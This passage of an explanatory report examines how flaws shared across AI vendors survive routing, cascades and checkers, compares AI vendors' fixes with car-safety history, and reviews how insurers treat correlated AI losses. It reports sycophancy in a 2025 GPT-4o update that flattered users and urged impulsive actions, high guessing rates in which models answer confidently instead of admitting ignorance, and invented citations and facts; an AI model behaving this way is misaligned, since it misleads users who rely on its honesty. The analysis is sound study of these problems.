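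Most of the shortfall came from queries that only a few models could answer. On four of the benchmarks, these made up 9% to 16% of queries but more than half of the shortfall. Increasing the training data from about 23,000 to 302,000 queries, with a larger network and fuller training, added only 1.24 points on average. A simple method that finds similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them did as well as the elaborate ones. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt before they choose.

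A router that works this way can protect a buyer from a flaw specific to one vendor if the flaw affects a whole category of task, such as chemistry. The router is unlikely to catch a flaw that appears on scattered queries with no obvious similarity.

### Trials that report larger gains

A more encouraging trial, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested routers on 13 leading models from eight providers. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, and the largest cost saving at equal accuracy was 31.7%. Saving money is easier than improving accuracy because a router only has to recognise easy queries that a cheap model can handle. But the commercial router of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many vendors' models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. The comparison is not quite equal because this router chooses from its own list of models,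 which users cannot change.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues, most of whom work at Martian, a company that develops routing software, report the largest figures in *The Capability Frontier* (2026). They combined 21 models on 16 benchmarks and report 54% fewer errors than each benchmark's best model. That figure assumes a perfect router, so it is comparable to Chen's ceiling, not to the results of his working routers. On the same measure, a perfect router would cut errors by a similar 57% on Chen's mixed set and by 80% on his hard set (from 15% to 3%).

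The 54% is also an average of 16 percentages, so a large percentage cut in a tiny error rate counts as much as the same percentage cut in a big one. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is about 36% fewer errors overall. Fowler and colleagues also report a cut of 82%, but it assumes that the buyer runs every model several times and has a free judge that always recognises a right answer, in which case undetected flaws would not be a problem.

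Models that build on each other's work can get past the ceiling, because together they can reach an answer that none of them would have given alone. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to divide a problem into as many as five steps and assign each to a model such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It might ask one model to devise an algorithm and another to write the code. The system averaged 77.3% on seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.

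Part of that gain comes from choosing among vendors. Gemini did better than GPT-5 on two of the seven tests, and a buyer who used the best model for each test would have averaged 75.8%. Collaboration added the remaining gain of about 1.5 points. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), four models that worked together also matched or beat the strongest of them on three benchmarks. Collaboration can repair a shared mistake if one model's partial work helps another to avoid it, but if all the models have learned the same falsehood, collaboration probably won't correct it.

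### Cascades depend on the check

A cascade needs a way to decide which of the cheaper model's answers to trust. In one of Chen's trials, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and if the answers disagreed, the cascade sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8. On their own, GPT-5-nano was 75% accurate and Opus was 92% accurate. The cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than one that sent the same share of questions to Opus at random. When Chen added noise until the disagreement check was no better than chance, almost all of that advantage disappeared.

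A second model can check answers, but it may accept wrong ones. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI models, which did not see the correct answers, check a small Qwen model's solutions to hard mathematics problems. The Qwen model got 39% of the problems wrong. If a checker accepts a share v of the wrong solutions, customers receive wrong answers to at least 0.39 × v of all queries.

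GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions, which let errors through on about 16% of queries. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of them and let errors through on 2% of queries. But GPT-4.1 also rejected many correct solutions and sent 46% of queries to the expensive model, so the buyer lost much of the saving the cascade was meant to provide.

Improving the cheap model makes its errors harder to catch. When GPT-4o mini checked answers to school arithmetic problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from a Qwen model 28 times as large. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's subtler mistakes. A checker is also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it has learned the same falsehood as the cheap model. Once it accepts the answer, the query never reaches the stronger model.

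A stronger second tier may also add little. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade that decides whether a source supports a claim. A cheap program judged every claim and passed 29.9% of them to a leading language model. The cascade cost 61 times as much as the cheap program alone and raised accuracy by 0.83 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 23% for the cheap program alone, but statistical tests disagreed about whether the improvement was real.

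Firms that run a cascade often track its quality by the share of answers that the checker accepts, which can hide a serious decline. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to the answers that its checker had rejected, a method meant to make the cascade cheaper over time, but the model got worse. Measured by the checker, the error rate of the answers that customers received stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. They ran the experiment only once, but the gap is too large to be bad luck. They could detect the gap because they had the correct answers, so a firm that uses a cascade needs to check a random sample of the accepted answers against something other than its checker.

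## Case histories: firms that fixed, or left, a flaw common to their industry

Buying from several vendors does not remove a flaw they all share, so buyers depend on some vendor deciding to fix it. By the formula for first movers, that vendor profits if enough buyers notice the fix, rivals take long enough to copy it, and the vendor does not lose too many sales elsewhere because of it. Carmakers have faced this decision over crash safety since the 1950s, and AI vendors have now faced it over flattery and guessing.

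### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

American cars of the mid-1950s had much the same dangers, whichever company made them. In a crash, the steering column could crush the driver's chest, doors sprang open and threw people out, and passengers hit hard dashboards. Buyers could not discover these dangers by comparing cars in a showroom, and no one published crash results.

Ford fitted all its 1956 cars with a recessed steering wheel and stronger door latches, and sold padded dashboards and lap belts as inexpensive options. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, made safety the theme of the advertising. Within months, Ford went back to advertising style and performance.

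Production figures give little support to the conclusion, drawn by many in the industry, that safety doesn't sell. Henry Ford II is said to have remarked that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Chevrolet did outsell Ford in 1956, but by less than in 1955. Between the two model years, Ford's output fell by about 3%, from roughly 1.45 million cars to 1.41 million, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8%, from roughly 1.70 million to 1.57 million. This doesn't prove that safety sold, because the two makers' cars also differed in styling and engines, and the whole market was shrinking after a record year.

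Accounts of the share of buyers who paid extra for seat belts range from about 2% to about 14%. The lower figure would mean poor sales, while the higher one would be a respectable first year for an unfamiliar option.

Whatever buyers thought, Ford had almost no lead to profit from, because Chevrolet offered belts and a padded dashboard as options in the same model year but advertised other things. According to a widely repeated story, executives at General Motors, Chevrolet's owner, also pressed Ford to drop the campaign because they feared it would frighten people away from cars in general. Most of the features became universal only when US federal safety standards took effect in 1968.

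### Volvo gives away its seat belt

Early seat belts either crossed only the lap, leaving the head and chest free to swing forward, or buckled over the abdomen, where the buckle could injure the wearer. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, patented a belt whose lap and chest straps met beside the hip and could be fastened with one hand. Volvo began fitting it to front seats that year and let other makers use the patent for free.

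By the formula, this looks like a mistake, because Volvo immediately invited its rivals to copy the fix. But rivals were slow to adopt it. The United States did not require this kind of belt in front seats until the 1974 models, about 15 years later. The design was free, so its price can't explain the delay. Weak demand is a better explanation, because even in 1983 only about 14% of American drivers wore a belt.

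Vendors can use data to make a hidden benefit visible, as Volvo did with the seat belt. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of 28,000 accidents in Sweden, in which unbelted people had died at almost any speed but no belted person had died below 60 miles per hour. Volvo went on to build a lasting reputation for safety. That reputation also rests on decades of other work, and it is unknown whether it earned the company more than the patent could have.

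### Crash ratings from 1979

In 1979 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began publishing crash results for individual car models. It drove each car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour and recorded the forces on dummies in the front seats. The law required a test at only 30. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so the faster test involved about 36% more. Every car on sale had passed the legal test, but the faster one revealed differences between them.

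Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, reported in 1994 that in real head-on collisions between two cars, the belted driver of a car with good scores was about 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of one with poor scores.

There is much less evidence that buyers acted on the scores. Pruitt and Hoffer (2004), in *Crash Test Dummies?*, studied crash tests shown on American television and found little sign that the results affected sales or the makers' share prices. The best-known counterexample is the Rover 100, a small car descended from a 1980 design. It received one star when Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, published its first ratings in 1997. Sales fell sharply and Rover stopped making it within the year, though the car was already due for replacement.

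When the Euro NCAP crash tests started, carmakers complained that no car could ever earn four stars for protecting its occupants. They changed their designs anyway, and the Volvo S40 earned four stars within months.

Ratings can also expose a weakness that nearly all makers share. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, strikes a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all premium or near-premium, only three were rated acceptable or better. Makers strengthened their cars, and good ratings became common. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there, and several makers had fixed only the side that the original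 test measured.

The first-mover formula leaves out how a rating can hurt the makers that score worst. When a testing body buys cars and crashes them whether or not the maker agrees, a maker with one star in a market where most have four can lose sales, even if nobody will pay extra for a fifth star.

### OpenAI and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Claude and Gemini models of the time gave way to users' objections about as often as ChatGPT did, so sycophancy in general was a shared flaw, but the sudden increase was specific to OpenAI.

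OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its managers decided to release the update because of the users' response.

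OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit sycophancy. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

The trial was in effect a small market test in which people compared two versions and preferred the worse one, at least over a short period. OpenAI reversed the decision after two days of wider use and feedback, and it did not need a rival's product to recognize the fault.

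In August, users pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and said it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke flattery. It removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as by far the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Within days, as users cancelled subscriptions, OpenAI restored the model for paying users (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*), and Sam Altman promised a warmer tone. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, called the abrupt removal an oversight and promised to give notice in future (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*).

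When OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in early 2026, users protested again. Fortune (2026) called them a small group, but the hosts of a live podcast with Altman said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

The GPT-4o these customers wanted back was the version from before the April update, so they were not simply demanding flattery. Some may have missed a familiar tone, or a model that suited their way of working. But warmth and agreement are hard to separate, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the flattering responses. For a flaw like this, the formula's L, the profit a vendor loses because of the fix, includes profit from customers who leave because the flaw is gone. If 50,000 subscribers at $20 a month cancel, the vendor loses $1 million in monthly revenue, while customers who benefit from franker answers may not notice any change.

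OpenAI's first statement on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests a way around the conflict. OpenAI argued that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, and it promised users more control. A vendor that lets people choose can keep both groups of customers, but those who most want agreement will go on getting it.

### Google and guessing

Guessing gives a cleaner test of the economic models because an outside firm measured it. Before Artificial Analysis (2025) first published its test on 16 November 2025, buyers could find individual wrong answers but could not easily compare vendors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out two days later and had a guessing rate of 88%.

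In December, Google DeepMind (2025) was promoting the same model as the leader in factual accuracy, reporting a score of 68.8% on its own factuality tests and a rise from 54.5% to 72.1% on a set of short factual questions. Both claims can be true of a model that almost always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash then made headlines for a guessing rate of 91%. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that this did not mean 91% of the model's answers were wrong. When Mashable asked Google why its model documentation gave no data on the problem, a spokesperson talked mainly about helpfulness, tone and sycophancy.

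Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, ten and a half months after the first results. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured a guessing rate of 15%, down from 88%. The 4% quoted since then comes from the revised questions. The lower guessing rate came with lower accuracy. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, 5 percentage points below Google's previous large model and 13 below GPT-6 Astra.

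Google did not make this improvement central to its sales pitch. Its launch post presented Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. By November the company was advertising the improvement as one of several selling points. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google said a later model, Neon, had the lowest rate yet in internal tests on Antigravity, its coding product.

It is not yet possible to tell whether Google gained any customers. It offered Argon at half price and at first only to selected users. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google gave the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon first to approved cyber-security defenders. A buyer who wanted a model that admits when it doesn't know something could not simply switch to either.

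By the autumn, the largest rivals had not reduced their guessing either. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed about as often as Anthropic's models had a year earlier, and OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Command A+, from the smaller vendor Cohere, had the third-lowest rate in the test, at 14%.

### What a ranking pays for a lower guessing rate

Many buyers never look at the guessing rate itself. They look at a composite score, which averages many tests into one number. In the current version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on its factual questions and 5% to not guessing. Together they contribute

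100 × [0.10·A + 0.05·(1 − h)]

points, where A is the share of right answers and h the guessing rate. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth two of guessing rate.

This formula strongly discourages guessing, despite the small weight. Suppose a model knows 60 answers in 100 and could get 8 of the other 40 right by guessing. If it guesses on all 40, it gains 0.8 points for accuracy but loses 5 points because its guessing rate rises from 0% to 100%. The rate rises that far because the model now gives a wrong answer to every question it doesn't get right.

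The current leaders are Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 62, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). If OpenAI cut Astra's guessing rate from 59% to 4% and nothing else changed, the model would gain 2.75 points and almost catch Fable. The change would be worth making even if accuracy on these questions fell by 27 points. Since OpenAI has not made it, either the fix is harder than it looks from outside, it would lower the model's scores on other tests, or OpenAI does not train for this index.

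Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above its predecessor. Astra guessed more, which lowered its score by less than half a point, and gains in other skills more than offset the loss. Google made a similar tradeoff with Carbon, which guesses more than Argon but scored 9 points higher and took first place.

The reward also depends on decisions the vendor doesn't control. At launch, Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the index. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests, and Argon scored 50 against Astra's 57, though neither model had changed.

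Firms that rank AI models can treat a fault as disqualifying instead of averaging it into a score. In one of its legal tests, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material fabrication, however good the rest is. A model that meets every requirement on 60 of 100 tasks but invents something important in 6 of those 60 scores 54. A law firm would learn more from that score than from a composite in which not guessing counts for 5%. For financial work, Artificial Analysis suggests a weighting that also gives 5% to avoiding invented figures and citations.

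### Selling good conduct

Some vendors use their models' good behaviour as a selling point. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers that they could delegate work to it with greater confidence. Its evidence was its own test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope, which Astra did 0% of the time.

The claim differs from a crash rating in two ways. OpenAI designed the test and published no results for Anthropic's or Google's models, so a buyer could not use it to choose between vendors. In the same announcement, OpenAI also promised higher scores in science and office work, and computer tasks finished in about half the time, so even if sales had jumped, nobody could have traced the increase to conduct.

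Two months later, the reception of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how quickly buyers can react to faults they find in use. Eight minutes after the release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable, 极客公园 reports. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school found it very unstable, and developers complained of poor communication and more invented facts. These are first impressions from a few prominent people, so they are weak evidence about sales. Price may matter more. The model costs about $4 per task on the index, against $26.54 for Fable 5.2, so a firm that chooses it saves more than $22 a task and can spend part of that on checking the output.

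### Whether an outside score made fixes pay

| Case | Published outside score | Cost of the fix | Buyers' response | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1956 | No | Modest parts, partly sold as options | Disputed | Offered similar options the same year |
| Volvo, 1959 | No | Licence fees forgone | Few Americans wore belts | Followed over about 15 years, largely by law |
| Crash ratings, from 1979 | Yes | Redesigned structures | Little measured effect on sales, with exceptions | Improved what the tests measured |
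| Flattery in ChatGPT, 2025 | No | A withdrawn update, then cancelled subscriptions | Some wanted the old model back | No clear response |
| Guessing, 2025–26 | Yes | Some accuracy | Unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic had not followed by autumn 2026 |

In the two cases with an outside score, firms at least partly fixed the fault without waiting for a law. Google's case also fits the idea that a published score hurts the worst performer more than it helps the best. Google had the most embarrassing results and changed the most, while vendors in the middle stayed where they were. This could easily be a coincidence, since the evidence covers only one vendor and one year.

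None of the cases shows that buyers paid for the fix. Pruitt and Hoffer's result is evidence that they didn't, since the tests were public, dramatic and easy to understand. So is the case of GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached second place while guessing more than its predecessor. Carmakers may have responded to ratings for reasons largely unrelated to sales, such as fear of lawsuits, new regulation or bad press. AI vendors have some of the same fears, but crash tests measure the risk of death and injury, while most wrong answers to factual questions cause no visible harm.

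The Ford and Volvo cases don't show what effect a published safety score would have had, because nobody was publishing one. If buyers in 1956 could have read which cars' doors stayed shut in a crash, Chevrolet could not have matched Ford just by listing a few options.

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember Ford's campaign because it made a neat story for executives who already believed that safety doesn't sell, and Volvo's patent because the company has told the story ever since. A firm that quietly fixed a common fault and gained nothing has no reason to publicise it, and a fault that no firm ever fixed may not have a name. Even if the five cases were a fair and independent sample and a rule had held in all of them, it could still fail almost half the time. A rule that holds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of holding in five cases in a row.

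A stronger study would follow every model that an outside tester has scored, including the obscure ones. Artificial Analysis had results for 86 models when it revised its guessing test in October 2026, and it publishes the rate for each new model. A researcher who also had monthly sales by model could check whether customers switch after a rate changes, controlling for price and general ability. AI vendors rarely publish those sales figures.

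## Interviews and insurers' reports: how buyers and insurers treat shared failure

AI vendors rarely publish sales by model, so the best evidence of how firms choose among them comes from surveys, and most of the people who run those surveys have something to sell.

### Why firms buy from several vendors

The most informative survey of 2026 comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's models were in production use at 78% of these companies and Anthropic's at 44%, so at least 22% used both. More than 80% used three or more models. As a check, a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, where the shares were about 85% for OpenAI and nearly 55% for Anthropic.

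Most enterprise customers of Okta, which sells login software, used more than one AI platform in June 2026, according to the company's records (Okta, 2026). Okta thinks the true share is higher, because its figures leave out firms that reach models through a cloud provider. But two platforms can run on the same vendor's model.

Firms mostly gave quality and price as their reasons for buying from several vendors or switching models. A survey by a16z (2025) found that firms bought from several vendors mainly because different models were better at different jobs, and partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Dataiku, which sells software for building AI applications, reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched models at least once, mostly to cut costs. In *Change* (2026), a survey by the file-storage company Box, 44% said that using several models was the best way to expand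 their use of AI, 23% said they standardised on one, and 32% said it depended on the use.

A firm that buys for these reasons usually gives each job to one vendor. If it uses Claude for programming and GPT for customer letters, it gets only one answer to each question, so it never sees the models disagree. The surveys' headline figures don't show how many firms buy a second model to catch the first one's errors or to keep working during an outage.

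### Concentration risk and correlation risk

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that the insurer Zurich wrote with the University of St.Gallen, came out in late November 2026. The university's researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September.

Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the report distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration risk arises when many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic, even if they have no supplier in common.

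Two banks face concentration risk if they use different vendors' models that run in the same data centre. If the data centre loses power, both banks' systems stop, and both know within minutes. If the models instead run in different places but both underrate self-employed loan applicants, both systems keep working and neither bank has any reason to suspect a problem. Shared flaws like this may come to light only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026).

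Correlation risk is therefore an insurer's term for the damage a shared flaw can do. A second vendor protects a buyer against many cases of concentration risk but helps much less against correlation risk.

The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The mildest zone contains limited losses with clear causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover. Another contains risks with clear causes that can hit many companies at once. A third contains errors that are hard to explain and for which it is unclear who is liable. The worst contains systemic risks whose size and causes nobody can determine in advance. A risk can move between zones as more firms adopt AI or improve their controls.

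These zones classify risks, and the report gives no probabilities for them. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report also did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Nearly three quarters of the people interviewed work for a single insurer, which may one day sell cover against the risks they described. The only past failure Cueto mentions is the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024. It involved a single supplier and had no direct connection to AI. The evidence that different vendors' models make the same mistakes comes from the benchmark studies, not from these interviews.

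Zurich advises firms to map their AI use beyond their direct suppliers, to limit what AI systems may do, and to test whether they could override an AI decision, switch to an alternative or keep critical work going during a disruption. Switching helps in an outage, but a firm facing a flaw that all vendors share needs to be able to override the AI or work without it, and its staff must first notice the problem.

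### What an insurer can learn that a buyer cannot

An insurer sees claims from many customers, so it can learn how often a flaw does harm even if every vendor's model has it.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 law firms, half of which use AI to draft court filings. The models from vendors A, B and C invent citations equally often. In one year, 50 of the 5,000 firms that use AI make a claim over a bad filing, compared with 10 of the other 5,000. Comparing the vendors would show no difference, but the claim rate is 1% for firms that use AI and 0.2% for firms that don't. If the average claim costs $20,000, using AI adds $160 a year to a firm's expected losses. The insurer would have to check that the two groups of firms are otherwise alike, and could then charge the AI users $160 more.

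That charge would give vendors a reason to fix the flaw. A vendor whose model stopped inventing citations could save each customer up to $160 a year, or about $13 a month. In the earlier example of two models priced at $20 and $25, that saving would more than cover the $5 difference. Lawyers would not need to understand the flaw to switch, because they would see the saving on their insurance bill. The charge would therefore raise the share of buyers who switch because of a fix, which is s in the first-mover formula.

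Insurers have supported safety standards and tests before. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the association that drafts American fire codes, and that car insurers fund the institute whose crash tests exposed weaknesses that most makers shared. Some insurers already apply an absolute standard to AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target or error rate with a customer and pays out if the model does worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist in San Francisco, insures only firms whose AI agents pass an outside evaluation every quarter.

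The law-firm example works only if the insurer knows which firms use AI. If it had not asked, it would have seen 60 claims from 10,000 firms and had no way to connect 50 of them with AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, which CSIS cites, respondents said that insurers collect little data on AI use when they write policies. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many AI losses fall under cyber, directors' and liability policies, so confirmed AI claims understate the total. Insurers also receive a claim only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the insured firm.

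A vendor that fixes a shared flaw also needs a way to prove the fix to insurers. The broker Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that insurers without independent access to models may add a margin for uncertainty to every premium (Insurance Business, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). The vendor's customers would then pay the same margin as everyone else, despite the fix.

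People who hope that insurers will improve AI often point to cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that cyber insurers ask detailed questions about a firm's safeguards and charge less for good ones. But CSIS also cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, the insurers arguably also helped to finance the attackers. An insurer can therefore have better information than its customers without using it to make them safer.

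### A thousand policies

Shared failures make an insurer's information valuable, but they can also make the risk too dangerous to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an AI error. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $1 million in total. The number of claims will be between 4 and 16 in more than 95 years out of 100. If the insurer keeps $2 million on hand, enough for 20 claims, it will run short less than once in 500 years.

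Now suppose that all the losses come from one flaw that, in any given year, harms either every customer or none. Each customer's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the average is still 10 claims a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the remaining year there are 1,000, costing $100 million.

If keeping money on hand costs the insurer 8% a year, keeping $2 million costs $160,000, or $160 per policy. Keeping $100 million costs $8 million, or $8,000 per policy. With the $1,000 of expected losses added, the price of a policy rises from $1,160 to $9,000, although the average loss has not changed.

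Most real cases lie between these extremes. The formula for a panel's effective number of votes also applies to policies, with φ as the correlation between two customers' losses.

| Correlation φ | Average claims per year | Standard deviation of yearly claims | Equivalent number of independent policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

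A correlation of only 0.01 leaves the insurer with the equivalent of 91 independent policies. Selling more policies hardly helps, because at that correlation the equivalent number can never exceed 100.

Losses that arrive together also remove the insurer's information advantage. If all 1,000 claims come in one year out of 100, an insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no claims in its first ten years and could easily conclude that the flaw does no harm.

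A shared flaw can cause losses at different times. If every vendor's model invents citations, different law firms will get into trouble over different filings throughout the year, much as they would if each vendor's flaws were independent. Claims arrive together when a single event triggers them, such as a faulty update, an attack that works on many models, or a court ruling that a common practice was illegal all along. Insurers could cover the steady losses and limit what they pay for the simultaneous ones.

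### Warnings and exclusions

In March 2026, the insurance broker Gallagher Re published a paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. The paper warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, according to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Insurers normally spread the cost of a storm by also covering places it doesn't reach, but losses from a model used everywhere have no such geographic limit. In November, the broker Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses, according to Visavadia (2026) in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*.

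Both warnings mainly concern concentration risk, which arises when many firms rely on one model or provider. Gallagher Re and Aon earn money by arranging cover, so they benefit when firms worry about gaps in it.

Many American insurers have prepared to stop covering AI losses. CSIS reports that standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups filed to exclude AI losses, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A firm could lose its cover because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI did not cause the harm.

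AIG has permission to exclude generative AI but has said it has no current plans to do so. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI. A July report by AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies like these, where insurers haven't priced it.

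Neither a policy that doesn't mention AI nor one that excludes AI losses gives vendors a reason to fix a shared flaw. The first costs the same whichever model the customer uses. The second leaves the whole loss with the customer, who then has more reason to want the flaw fixed but doesn't learn which vendor has fixed it.

Customers can seldom pass such losses on to the vendor, though several vendors cover their customers against copyright claims. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and others have similar terms. A firm that spends $240,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most $240,000. These limits weaken Zuckerberg's argument that liability keeps vendors careful, at least when a business customer is harmed, though people outside the contract can still sue.

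Firms want insurance cover for generative AI. The Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (2025) surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and CSIS adds that more than two thirds would pay at least 10% more for such cover. Specialist insurers sell some, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

### The CSIS proposals

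A CSIS paper argues that insurers cannot yet price AI risk because it fails three of the nine conditions in the Berliner test, which insurers have used since the 1980s to decide whether they can cover a risk. The largest possible loss is too big, according to the paper, and insurers can't see how customers use AI. The paper gives the third failure as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another. Past losses range from 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot's false statement to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

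The first of the paper's four proposals is a national database of AI incidents. Reports would be voluntary and anonymous for routine failures and compulsory for severe ones. The database is modelled on a system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in return for some protection from penalties. Of the four proposals, this one would do the most to reveal shared flaws, because it would collect reports from different vendors' customers in one place.

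CSIS also wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. Buyers would at least learn which losses they would bear themselves.

Another proposal is for governments to license independent organisations to test AI systems against measurable standards. Such a test could find a flaw that every vendor's product has, if the standard covers it. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organisations from July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

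The last proposal is a government guarantee for catastrophic losses, modelled on American insurance for nuclear plants. Each company would bear the first part of a loss, an industry fund would pay the next part, and the government would pay only beyond that. The AIUC report suggested about $500 million for the first part and a fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The guarantee could make simultaneous losses insurable, but it would not remove the flaw that causes them, and it could make vendors less careful. CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the American guarantee for terrorism losses partly because companies would lose their own money first.

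Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They wrote that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and that three of CSIS's own proposals would mainly give insurers better information sooner. It adds that the government guarantee would never have to pay out if Abraham and Sharkey are right.
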